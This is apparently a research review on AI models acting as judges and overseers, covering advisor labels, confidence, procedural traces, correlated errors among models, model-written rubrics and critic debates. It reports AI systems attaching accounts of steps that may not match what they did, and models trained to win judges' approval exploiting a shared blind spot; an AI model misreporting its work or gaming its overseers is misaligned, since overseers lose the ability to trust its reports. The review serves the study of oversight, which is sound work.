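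In a second experiment, models received opposite answers from one person and one other language model. They changed their own answer in only about 4–13% of cases. When they did, they sided with the person in 81–95% of cases if the person was an expert, but more often with the other language model if the person was a friend.

These results matter for an overseer because labels are easy to fake. In the experiment by Brown and colleagues, the note that made Claude judges abandon correct verdicts also described its author as a domain expert. An overseer has more reason to believe such a description if the developer's software adds it than if the advisor or the model under review could have written it.

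People also take other signs that are easy to produce as evidence of expertise. Kämmer and colleagues list several, including abstract language, a high price and a precise number. For example, an advisor who says the river Po is 366 km long may seem more expert than one who says 400 km, though both figures are far too low, since the river is about 650 km long.

### Confidence and reasons

Confident advisors influence people more than hesitant ones do. This is often reasonable, because people who know more tend to be more confident. Kämmer and colleagues also report that advisors lose credibility if they express great confidence and turn out to be wrong. That penalty discourages bluffing, but it only works if someone later learns the correct answer. An AI judge that sees each advisor once, with no record of earlier cases, can't impose it.

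One measure of an AI advisor's confidence is how often it gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested this measure on 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students had collected for a course. Each question went to a model 50 times. A given model was right more often on questions where its answers agreed more, but the relation was weak, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59.

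GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model but the least reliable guide. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, it gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those its usual answer was wrong. When the smaller GPT-4.1 mini reasoned step by step and met the same 80% threshold, its usual answer was wrong in 28% of cases. Asking GPT-4.1 mini how confident it was didn't clearly predict its accuracy better than measuring how often it repeated an answer, though this comparison used only 50 questions.

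Much stronger models have replaced GPT-4.1, and they get far fewer of these questions wrong. But three Claude models, up to Opus 4.7, showed the same overconfidence in a smaller check, so greater ability may not remove the problem. A model can give the same answer each time because it has learned either the correct answer or a misconception.

Reasons can be better evidence than confidence because a judge can check some of them. People prefer advice backed by formal analysis to advice backed by intuition, and in one study they preferred information about the options to a recommendation alone. A judge can check a reason such as "the reviews complain about the price" by reading the reviews, but a claim such as "I verified every requirement" describes work that the judge never saw.

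### Accounts of how the work was done

AI systems often attach such claims to their output in a procedural trace, an account of the steps they say they took, which may not match what they did. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how these traces affect five AI overseers, using 19 tasks built from real restaurant reviews. In each task, a user wanted a restaurant that met several criteria, such as low prices, good food and good service. An assistant recommended a restaurant that met either all the criteria or all but one. The overseer saw the reviews, always including one that exposed the failure, and had to accept or reject the recommendation.

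The researchers varied only the trace. Some recommendations had no trace, some had a four-step summary, and others had a detailed explanation of every criterion. The longest traces also included a claim that the criterion the bad restaurant failed had been double-checked. Good and bad recommendations came with traces from the same templates, so the length of a trace did not indicate quality.

Overseers caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations however detailed the trace was, and 98% of the time they named the criterion that the restaurant had failed. But they wrongly rejected 60% of the good recommendations when they saw a detailed trace, compared with 39% when they saw none, even though every trace argued for acceptance.

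Signal detection theory separates two causes of error. Sensitivity is how well a judge can tell good work from bad, and the criterion is how much doubt it needs before it rejects work. The traces barely affected sensitivity but moved the criterion towards rejection. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, which could look like a loss of ability to someone who measured only accuracy.

The effect varied widely between models. With the longest trace, Qwen3 Next 80B wrongly rejected 96% of good recommendations, up from 58% with no trace. Gemma 3 27B's rate went up by 21 points, to 58%, and MiniMax M2.5's by 22 points, to 75%. The rate rose by only 8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 11 points for Claude Opus 4.7, too little to distinguish from no effect.

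In about 60% of the wrongful rejections, the overseer's stated reason was that the reviews didn't name the restaurant they described. When the researchers added the restaurant's name to each review, that complaint disappeared and the odds of a wrongful rejection fell by about two-thirds. Longer traces still made wrongful rejections more common among the three open-weight models, and Qwen's rate rose from 25% to 65%. A detailed trace contains more claims, and these overseers sometimes treated a claim they couldn't confirm as false.

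A stricter overseer may be worth having if missed errors do serious harm. When the reviews didn't include restaurant names, a detailed trace reduced the share of bad recommendations accepted from 1.4% to zero but raised the share of good ones rejected by 21 percentage points. If half of the recommendations are bad, this tradeoff is worthwhile only when accepting a bad one does at least 15 times as much harm as rejecting a good one.

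Nineteen tasks of one kind are a narrow basis for general conclusions. The study's five overseers are also too few to show why the Claude models resisted the effect, since those models differ from the others in developer, size and training. The evidence of every failure was in plain view, and a polished trace might still hide an error that takes more work to find.

The same experiment shows why a judge can't rely on every advisor's stated confidence. When Gemma wrongly rejected a good recommendation, its average confidence was 75.6 out of 100, compared with 91.3 when it correctly accepted one. Qwen's averages in the same two cases were 94.4 and 94.9. If these models advised another judge, that judge could treat low confidence from Gemma as a useful warning but would learn almost nothing from Qwen's confidence.

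### An advisor's stake in the verdict

A good track record protects a judge against an advisor's accidental errors, but not against an advisor with a stake in the verdict. People discount advice more when they suspect deliberate bias than when they suspect an honest mistake, but their response to motives is inconsistent. They may still follow an advisor with a conflict of interest too closely, and they sometimes reject good advice because of the conflict.

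In studies that Kämmer and colleagues review, disclosing an advisor's conflict of interest sometimes made people more willing to follow biased advice. Some took the disclosure as a sign of expertise, while others felt pressure to help the advisor or feared that rejecting the advice would look like distrust.

It is unclear whether AI judges consider what an advisor stands to gain from a verdict. Kapetanovic, Brown, Bajaj and their colleagues varied scores, notes and labels, but didn't mention in their prompts that the advisor would gain from a particular verdict. The agents in *Under the Influence* rated malicious advice lower than helpful advice, but they could have done so by judging its content, without considering who would benefit.

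An AI advisor can also be biased without any motive. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025), nine AI judges marked free-text answers from other models without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5 72B, marked 71% of the answers by its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B as correct, but only 67% of those by Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

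In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. The likely cause is that a judge working from its own knowledge will accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. The judges also underrated more accurate models, sometimes marking their correct answers wrong. An advisor's approval is therefore weaker evidence when the advisor is closely related to the model under review.

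### Agreement among advisors

Agreement among advisors is good evidence when they make their mistakes independently. If they share errors, they may agree because they have all made the same mistake. People don't always make this distinction. *Do judges prefer advisors with dependent or independent errors?* (Wanzel, Rollwage and colleagues, 2021) found in six studies that people chose advisors with shared errors only when this didn't reduce accuracy. But when people received both kinds of advice in turn, they generally gave more weight to the advisors with shared errors, even if the independent ones were more accurate.

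This happened mainly because advisors with shared errors give similar estimates. Suppose a judge's first estimate is 100. Three advisors with shared errors say 118, 120 and 122, while three independent ones say 95, 120 and 145. Both groups average 120, but the judge's estimate looks wrong next to the first group because it lies outside their range, and reasonable next to the second because it lies inside theirs.

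Language models also respond to consensus. In Bajaj and Tiganj's first experiment, larger groups had more influence, although the label mattered more than group size. The prompt did not indicate whether the nine sources had reached their answers independently.

In a small example, three advisors check 1,000 answers and share one blind spot. They approve of long, tidy answers and overlook dangerous omissions, as in the long answer about warfarin. The blind spot leads all three to the wrong verdict on 100 answers. On the other 900, their errors are independent and each is right 90% of the time, which makes each right 81% of the time overall. The table compares them with three fully independent advisors who are also right 81% of the time.

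| Vote | Cases with the blind spot | Majority right with the blind spot | Majority right if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 0 | 757 | 87% | 99% |
| 2 to 1 | 243 | 90% | 81% |

A unanimous verdict is wrong about once in 80 cases when the advisors are independent, but about once in eight when they share the blind spot. If they share it, a majority verdict with one dissent is slightly more reliable than a unanimous one, because the dissent shows that the case lies outside the blind spot.

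Adding advisors with the same blind spot makes unanimity even less reliable. When nine of them agree, they are right only 78% of the time, less often than a single advisor is on average. Nine advisors seldom all agree on cases outside the blind spot, so a larger share of their unanimous verdicts comes from inside it. In a real blind spot, unlike this one, some advisors will avoid the error some of the time.

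The difference can change what a judge should do. Suppose a judge is 90% sure of its verdict, which is odds of 9 to 1, and all three advisors disagree with it. If they are independent, the odds in their favour are about 77 to 1, which outweighs the judge's 9 to 1, so the judge should switch. With the blind spot, the odds in their favour are only 6.5 to 1, so it should keep its verdict.

If training rewards the model under review for winning the advisors' approval, the model learns to write longer and tidier answers, and more cases fall into the blind spot. Once 300 of the 1,000 cases are in it, a unanimous verdict is right only 63% of the time.

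### How far AI models' errors overlap

Measurements on real models show substantial overlap. One summary is the effective number of judges, meaning how many independent judges would carry as much information as the panel. If n equally accurate judges have an average error correlation of r, then

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, which makes them equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, while nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one item in the whole test. In about half of these shared mistakes, the judges saw a contradiction between two sentences that didn't contradict each other.

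Hossain and colleagues found a lower correlation of 0.206 among ten open-weight judges that compared pairs of answers, so the ten were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. Using different model families, prompt styles or training seeds didn't remove the shared errors. By the formula, adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise the effective number above 1/r, which is about 2.6 for the first panel and 4.9 for the second.

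The largest survey, by Kim and colleagues, used two public leaderboards with 349 and 71 models. On the smaller one, where each question had three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. On the larger one, which mostly had ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company overlapped more, but models from different companies were not always independent. One model from Google and one from Writer, with no publicly stated connection between them, chose the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong.

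More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found the same with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would choose the same option. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options. By chance, both would be right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong option 1.3% of the time, or about 65% in total. If they actually agree 75% of the time, their similarity after correcting for chance is about 0.28. Without this correction, any two accurate models would look similar because both get most questions right.

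Among 130 models, those from different developers were more similar the more accurate they were. Similarity increased only slightly on harder questions, so this trend probably isn't just because the questions that accurate models still get wrong are hard for everyone. Wrong answer keys could explain some of the similarity, since accurate models would then agree on right answers that are marked wrong. Both studies used multiple-choice questions and models from early 2025 or before, so they don't show how similar today's models are when they write critiques or grade essays.

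Overlap can be even higher in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. By the formula above, the three are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The correlation among human forecasters is usually 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from other research with different questions. The choice of questions affects the correlation because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

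Agreement can still be useful where shared errors are rare. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement between different models could identify correct reasoning better than reward models trained to check each step. The panel was unanimous and wrong on only six of 198 science problems, and four of those were genuine shared errors. In all four, the models relied on the same convention or assumption, such as reporting a heat of formation per mole.

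The majority of a panel can also be wrong when one of its members is right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions, and at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. The majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, because the models that failed a question usually chose the same wrong option. On many of the questions the majority got wrong, a judge that counted votes would have rejected a correct minority answer that it might have recognised by checking the law.

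## Criteria written by models

Unlike a bare vote, a rubric gives a judge something to inspect. But most rubrics that models write barely change the verdict, and on hard cases a bad one can lower a judge's accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Rubrics written by people work much better, so choosing criteria seems harder for current models than applying them.

### How a model writes and applies a rubric

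The model writing the rubric usually starts from the user's prompt. Under Kawabata and Sugawara's instructions, the model first states what the user wants and what an ideal answer would contain. It then picks criteria from four headings (helpfulness, completeness, safety and instruction-following) and turns each into a question that should separate the better answer from the worse one. If the same model also judges with the rubric, the rubric is called self-generated.

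Some models that write criteria see the answers that the judge will compare, while others see only the prompt. A model that sees the answers can write criteria about real differences between them, but it can also include its own verdict in the criteria. For a mathematics problem whose solution was 72, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, wrote a criterion for checking whether the answer gave 72 or an incorrect value such as 120. A judge that relies on this criterion trusts Qwen3-8B's solution, just as it would trust a verdict given without reasons.

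The judge can read the whole rubric and then pick an answer, which leaves it free to ignore an item or to consider something the list omits. Alternatively, it can check each criterion separately and let a program add up the points:

score = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₘgₘ

Here g is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the weight of the criterion. The answer with the higher total wins. This makes the verdict easy to trace, but the judge can no longer overrule a bad list of criteria. Two answers that meet the same criteria also tie, however much they differ in other ways.

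### Common faults in the list

Models often miss requirements that the user never states. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric rewarded asking for the rate. The model's rubric covered only the arithmetic, so an answer that assumed 3% passed and one that asked for the rate failed.

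Another user wanted a program that would convert every SQL query into a query for a different database, which isn't realistic. The human rubric required the answer to admit this. The model's rubric required particular software libraries that the user hadn't mentioned. With that rubric, the judge preferred an answer that falsely claimed to handle all cases.

Kawabata and Sugawara counted the faults in 80 rubrics written by Qwen3-8B. About 34% relied on vague criteria such as "Is it accurate?", 26% contained an irrelevant criterion, 21% left out an important requirement and 13% demanded more than the prompt did. Only 35% had no fault. An irrelevant criterion can determine the verdict, while a vague one may do little harm if both answers pass it.

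Zhang and colleagues compared rubrics from five automatic methods with human ones. The methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and between 54% and 76% of the items they produced matched no human criterion. The researchers call these unmatched items hallucinations, though some may be sensible requirements that the annotators didn't write down. A model did the matching, and it agreed with a person on 79% of a sample, so the percentages are rough. The method that recovered the most human criteria starts from general criteria chosen by people.

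### What good and bad rubrics do to accuracy

Kawabata and Sugawara ran two experiments on hard pairs from RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models. In these pairs the worse answer is more polished, so a judge that looks at substance should have an advantage. The judges were two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Tulu3-8B, both trained to reason before choosing.

The first experiment gave each judge one rubric per pair, which the judge had written itself, and measured how much the rubric changed the probability of the correct verdict. Most rubrics barely changed it. Harmful changes clearly outnumbered helpful ones for Tulu3, while the two were more evenly balanced for Qwen3.

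These results could mean that the judges ignored the rubrics or that the rubrics contained little of use. To find out, the researchers had each model write five rubrics per pair and asked GPT-5 to grade them from 1 to 5. They counted rubrics graded 4 or 5 as good and those graded 1 or 2 as bad, then kept 300 pairs that had at least one good rubric and one bad one.

| Judge | No rubric | Random rubric | Good rubric | Bad rubric | Share of good rubrics needed to break even |
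|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.0% | 62.4% | 74.7% | 49.3% | 46% |
| Tulu3-8B | 50.3% | 48.3% | 58.5% | 39.6% | 57% |

The judges clearly responded to the rubrics, but how strongly is less certain because GPT-5's grades weren't independent of the outcome. GPT-5 saw both answers, though not the label, and was told to grade a rubric high if it would separate the answers correctly and low if it favoured the worse one. So whenever GPT-5 could tell which answer was better, it was partly sorting the rubrics by the verdict they would produce. A grader that saw only the prompt would probably have found a smaller gap between good and bad rubrics.

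The last column doesn't come from the paper but follows from its accuracies. If a share g of the rubrics is good and the rest are bad, the judge's expected accuracy is

g × accuracy with good rubrics + (1 − g) × accuracy with bad rubrics

Setting this equal to the accuracy without a rubric gives

g = (no rubric − bad) / (good − bad)

For Qwen3, the share of good rubrics needed to break even is (61.0 − 49.3) / (74.7 − 49.3), or 46%. Tulu3 needs a larger share because a bad rubric lowers its score by 10.7 points, while a good one raises it by only 8.2.

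The calculation leaves out middling rubrics and assumes that good ones are equally likely on every pair. A later test in the same paper, in which Kawabata and Sugawara gave the same judges mixtures of good and bad rubrics, allows a rough check. Qwen3 scored 73% when 90% of the rubrics were good and 52% when 10% were. Linear interpolation gives a break-even share of about 44%, close to the first estimate. Tulu3 scored 53% and 39%, which gives a break-even share of about 75%. With only 300 pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of almost three percentage points, so Tulu3's break-even share is very uncertain.

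Tulu3's own rubrics probably fell short of both figures. On a separate sample of 200 pairs, GPT-5 graded them 2.11 on average, compared with 3.15 for Qwen3's.

### Rubrics written by people

Zhang and colleagues tested how much better judges do with human-written criteria. They collected 1,147 pairs from existing datasets, keeping only difficult ones, such as those where the worse answer was at least 1.5 times as long as the better one or had better formatting. Two annotators independently wrote yes/no criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged the two lists. Most of the resulting rubrics had four to six items.

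The table shows the accuracy of seven judges with no rubric, with self-generated rubrics and with the human ones.

| Judge | No rubric | Self-generated | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
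| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Human rubrics beat self-generated ones by 22 to 28 points, with a median of 27. The gap wasn't clearly smaller for more capable judges. All seven judges still did better with self-generated rubrics than with none, but five of them improved by less than five points.

The gap was especially large on requests that a model should refuse. Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly on about 90% of the safety pairs with human rubrics, but on only 25–29%, depending on the method, with rubrics it had written itself. Those rubrics tended to reward answers for doing what the user asked.

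In a smaller test on 100 pairs, people also acted as judges. They chose correctly 92% of the time with human rubrics and 61% of the time with rubrics written by Gemini, while Gemini scored 83% and 54%. Switching from Gemini's rubrics to human ones therefore raised accuracy three to four times as much as replacing the AI judge with a person. People may have followed poor rubrics because they had been told to use them, so the 61% doesn't show how well they would have done with no rubric.

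Writing more rubrics didn't close the gap. GPT-4o mini scored 48.0% with four of its own rubrics per pair and 46.8% with 32. By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% accuracy with two items drawn at random from the human rubric and 85.3% with eight.

### Why self-generated rubrics can help or hurt

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, found that simple rubrics made judges much worse. They tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B on JudgeBench and PPE, a large collection of human preferences between chatbot answers. Each model wrote the rubrics it judged with.

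| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama, JudgeBench | Llama, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| Written with sample answers in view | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| Refined (best version) | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

The two studies start from different baselines. In RubricBench, judges without a rubric had to pick a winner with no explicit reasoning, from pairs chosen partly because the worse answer looks better. Two of the seven judges did worse than chance. Writing a rubric makes such a judge consider the request before choosing, which could help even if the criteria are mediocre.

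A second test on the same 1,147 pairs supports this explanation. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o mini's accuracy was 56.1% without a rubric, far above the 40.2% in the first test. Self-generated rubrics lowered it to 51.8%.

The tasks differ too. On JudgeBench, the judge usually has to work out which of two GPT-4o answers is correct. If the model writing the rubric hasn't solved the problem, its criteria may fit both answers equally well. On RubricBench, the worse answer often ignores something the user wanted, and a list of requirements can reveal that. But the difference in tasks can't fully explain the results, because prompt-only rubrics also lowered GPT-4o's score by 12 points on PPE, where the labels are ordinary human preferences.

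Shen and colleagues also added up the points for each criterion, so the judge couldn't fall back on its overall impression. Under their rule, an answer wins only if its total is higher. If they counted ties as errors, that would help explain accuracies below 50%. Kawabata and Sugawara also tried self-generated rubrics on JudgeBench, but their judges could choose freely after reading the rubric. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 60.1% to 60.8% for Qwen3 and from 35.8% to 35.2% for Tulu3. These scores are low partly because a pair counted as correct only if the judge chose the right answer in both orders. The models that wrote these rubrics had also seen the answers, so the scoring rule may not be the only reason the result was milder than Shen and colleagues'.

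Finally, the effect of self-generated rubrics depends on the judge. Across five judges on RubricBench, Sun and colleagues found changes from −6.1 points for a large Qwen3.5 model to +7.9 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The five judges averaged 57.4% without rubrics and 57.3% with them. GPT-5.4, which they tested separately, went from 61.1% to 60.3%.

A rubric can do more harm to a judge that already does well. On three general benchmarks for reward models, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0% without a rubric and 78.5% with rubrics it wrote itself. A developer should therefore compare a judge using a rubric with the best judge available without one. Almost any list of criteria may look useful if the baseline is a judge that isn't allowed to reason.

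### What makes rubrics better

Asking a model to revise its own rubric doesn't seem to help. In RubricBench, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 46.7% to 45.7% with more rounds of revision. The methods that have worked give the model writing the rubric information it didn't have, such as expert rubrics for similar questions, other answers to the prompt, or labels showing which answers people preferred.

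*RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) used physicians' rubrics from HealthBench as examples for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that wrote new rubrics. For each new question, the system retrieved 20 similar questions and showed the model their rubrics. The share of the physicians' criteria that the model missed fell from 56% to 41%, and the share of its own criteria with no counterpart in the physicians' rubric fell from 56% to 42%. However, the model's rubrics became more repetitive, with similar wording in 17% of item pairs instead of 13%.

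To see whether these rubrics were more useful, Dhole had a judge score physician-written answers with each kind and compared the scores with those from the physicians' rubrics. The rank correlation was 0.43 for rubrics written without examples, 0.47 with random examples and 0.55 with retrieved ones. Fine-tuning the rubric-writing model on physicians' rubrics brought its phrasing closer to theirs, but the correlation was only 0.46, so imitating how experts phrase criteria evidently doesn't ensure that a model chooses the right ones.

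Shen and colleagues instead showed the model writing the criteria eight sample answers to the prompt, four by GPT-4o and four by Gemini 2.5 Pro. If more than two of the samples met a criterion, the system split it into narrower ones. For example, "discusses safety" might become "mentions the bleeding risk" and "suggests a safer painkiller". The system then dropped criteria that overlapped or that favoured a weak model's answer over a strong model's, and repeated the process. The average rubric grew from about seven criteria to about 20.

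The researchers acknowledge that the filter based on the assumption that the stronger model's answer is better could remove a sound criterion. People sometimes prefer the weaker model's answer because it is shorter or more cautious.

Removing overlap matters because similar criteria count the same strength or fault several times. Shen and colleagues derive an upper limit on the error rate. In the simplest case, all criteria have equal weight and are equally informative, and the errors of every two of them are equally correlated. The limit is then

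error rate ≤ exp(−k·μ² / 2σ²)

Here μ is how strongly a criterion points towards the correct answer on average, σ is the spread of its errors, and k is the effective number of criteria. The formula for k is the same as for the effective number of judges on a panel. With a correlation of 0.3, seven criteria are equivalent to 2.5 independent ones, and 20 are equivalent to 3.0. Adding criteria that point towards the wrong answer would lower μ and could make the judge worse.

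On JudgeBench, the refined rubrics raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% to 73.3%. About 11 points of this 17.7-point gain depended on Gemini's answers, since accuracy was only 62.3% when all the sample answers came from GPT-4o. It is unclear from the experiment whether the writer learned the correct results from Gemini's solutions or learned better criteria from seeing more varied answers.

The method also did poorly on RubricBench. When Sun and colleagues reproduced it with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it scored 57.6%, slightly below the 59.0% for ordinary self-generated rubrics.

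Support Vector Rubrics learns from about 36,600 pairs of answers with known human preferences. For each pair, a model proposes criteria that distinguish the better answer from the worse one. The system stores these in a bank of about 1,000 criteria and learns how much weight to give each one and which ones suit a given prompt. Over three rounds, it finds pairs that it still gets wrong or only narrowly right and adds criteria that separate the two answers. It also generates plausible but inferior answers to expose further gaps in the criteria. The name comes from support vector machines, in which the examples closest to the boundary between two classes determine where the boundary lies.

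For a new prompt, the system selects six criteria, and the judge compares the two answers on each. An answer gets 1 point if it alone meets the criterion, plus 0.25 if the judge also prefers it on that criterion. The system then multiplies the result by the criterion's learned weight. Suppose one criterion for the warfarin question concerns bleeding risk and another concerns the dose, and Answer B gets 1.25 points on the first while Answer A gets 1.25 on the second. Equal weights produce a tie, but with weights of 2 and 0.5, Answer B wins by 2.5 to 0.625.

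With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the system scored 82.8% on RubricBench, almost equal to the 83.1% for human rubrics. Replacing the learned weights with equal weights for all six criteria lowered accuracy to 64.3%. With the same bank and no retraining, four other judges scored between 77.4% and 82.4%.

The learned criteria differed from the human ones. In about 27% of pairs, only one of the two rubrics led to the right verdict, and it was the human rubric about half the time. In one pair, the user had asked for a polished version of a self-introduction. The human rubric favoured the answer that contained the revised text, while the learned criteria favoured a neat list of suggestions.

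The training pairs came from HelpSteer3, one of the datasets from which RubricBench draws its pairs. Sun and colleagues removed overlapping text, but the system may still have learned preferences specific to that dataset. On the three general benchmarks, the system scored 87.2% and the judge alone scored 87.0%, so the system avoided the harm that self-generated rubrics did there but barely improved on the judge.

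A simpler option is to have a stronger model write the rubric. Rubrics by the larger Qwen3-32B raised Tulu3-8B's average score on four benchmarks from 55.0% to 70.4%, and Qwen3-8B's from 74.7% to 78.4%. The larger model had seen both answers, so some of its rubrics may have revealed which one was right. Kawabata and Sugawara also trained Qwen3-8B to write more helpful rubrics, which raised the share of rubrics without faults from 35% to 52.5%. Vague rubrics almost disappeared, but the share that demanded too much rose from 13% to 19%. The researchers also trained the judge to reject misleading criteria.

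### Sound criteria, wrong verdicts

Even with human rubrics, the judges in RubricBench were wrong on at least 15% of pairs. Some noticed that an answer failed an essential requirement and chose it anyway. In one case, the user needed a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that one answer was incomplete but preferred it because it explained the problem better. In another, the rubric required both a real professional quarterback and screenplay format. Neither answer had such a quarterback, so the judge counted the criteria each one met and picked the answer that met more.

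The first judge gave an essential requirement too little weight, and the second treated all the criteria as interchangeable. Zhang and colleagues suggest marking some criteria as binding and giving others explicit weights, which would at least specify which criteria the judge may trade off.

Judges also misread individual criteria. In *RUBRICEVAL*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave judges an instruction, an answer and one criterion, and asked whether the answer met it. People had written or checked all the criteria. The test has 3,486 cases, including 1,452 hard ones on which a panel of four models had repeatedly disagreed.

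On the hard cases, GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 56.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 55.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.1 reached 72.3%, Gemini 3 Pro 83.0% and o3 84.8%. o3's score is probably too high, because o3 was one of two models used to set the correct labels for these cases. The labels are also imperfect, matching people's decisions on 85% of a sample of 160. Judges do much better on easier criteria. GPT-4o, for example, scored 84.4% on the rest of the test.

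The models had particular trouble with criteria about formatting and about whether an answer stayed in an assigned role. GPT-4o was right on only 61% of criteria about the order of items. Ordinary software could check some of these requirements more reliably than a language model.

Judges are more accurate when they check one criterion at a time and reason before deciding. In a smaller comparison, GPT-4.1 had a balanced accuracy of 63.4% when it checked whole lists at once without reasoning. Reasoning raised this to 70.4%, checking criteria separately raised it to 75.5%, and doing both raised it to 82.2%. A small Qwen model improved from 61.0% to 77.4%. Checking 20 criteria separately takes 20 calls to the judge for every answer, instead of one.

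Checking each criterion separately, with reasoning, also reduced disagreement between judges. When three judges checked the same model's answers against all the criteria at once, without reasoning, the share of criteria they considered met ranged from 55% to 80%. With separate checks and reasoning, the range narrowed to 62–74%.

Careful checking doesn't help if a criterion's wording contradicts its points. One question in Dhole's study came from a woman in labour at a rural health post without a surgery unit. A rubric written without examples gave −5 points to an answer that "avoids suggesting any home management of complications". The writer presumably meant to penalise answers that suggested home management, but as worded, the criterion penalises safe answers.

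Five of the ten items in this rubric had the same fault. Those five carry penalties totalling −17 and the other five are worth +17, so an answer that met all ten would score zero. An answer that met the five positive items but also gave the dangerous advice could score the full 17. Mistakes like this may explain why physician-written answers averaged −0.035 when scored with such rubrics and 0.366 when scored with the physicians' own. With retrieved examples, the average was 0.408, and only one of the twelve items in the new rubric for the woman in labour had the fault.

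## Critiques written by models

Critiques have made AI judges much more accurate in some experiments and had no clear effect in others. Critiques help most when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A critic that can't see the requirements the answer had to meet can make the judge less accurate.

### Early critics and debates

The first critic models helped people rather than AI judges. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) trained models to point out flaws in summaries, and people who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) trained a critic based on GPT-4 to review computer code in which contractors had hidden bugs. The critic caught more of the bugs than experienced contractors, who typically spent 50 minutes on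 a review, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Longer critiques reported more real problems, but also more invented and trivial ones. Contractors who edited the model's critiques caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones.

Other researchers had models argue before a judge, either in a debate, where two models argue for different answers, or in consultancy, where one model argues unopposed. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate beat consultancy when the judge couldn't read the text that the question was about. They also found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weak AI judges on a wider range of tasks and found smaller gains or none when the judge could see all the material. Some of the benefit of debate may therefore have come from debaters quoting evidence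 that the judge lacked, rather than from better checking.

### A strong critic and a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues tested critics on tasks where the judge saw the whole problem and answer. The code tasks were 976 programming-contest problems, and an answer was right if it passed a set of hidden tests. The logic tasks were 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must work out a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new grid.

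A strong model, the proposer, wrote an answer and argued for it. The same model also played the critic, which could agree or disagree with the answer and gave its reasons, so neither side had to defend a position it thought was wrong. After the two sides exchanged arguments, a weaker judge decided whether the answer was right. In consultancy, there was no critic, and the judge saw only the proposer's answer and defence.

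The researchers measured the judges by macro-F1, which treats right and wrong answers as equally important even if one kind is much more common. Let a be the number of right answers that the judge accepts, b the wrong answers it accepts, c the right answers it rejects and d the wrong answers it rejects. Then

macro-F1 = ½ × [2a / (2a + b + c) + 2d / (2d + b + c)]

The first fraction is the F1 score for right answers, and the second is the F1 score for wrong ones. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right. A judge that accepts everything is 75% accurate, but its macro-F1 is 0.43 because it never catches a wrong answer. A judge that accepts 70 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones is 85% accurate and has a macro-F1 of 0.78.

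Adding the critic raised macro-F1 by 14.0 to 15.7 points in three of the five pairings of strong model and judge. One of these gains fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. In the other two pairings, the changes were +1.4 and −0.2 points, which could be due to chance. The logic results are imprecise because there were few puzzles. The 95% confidence interval for the largest gain runs from about 6 to 26 points.

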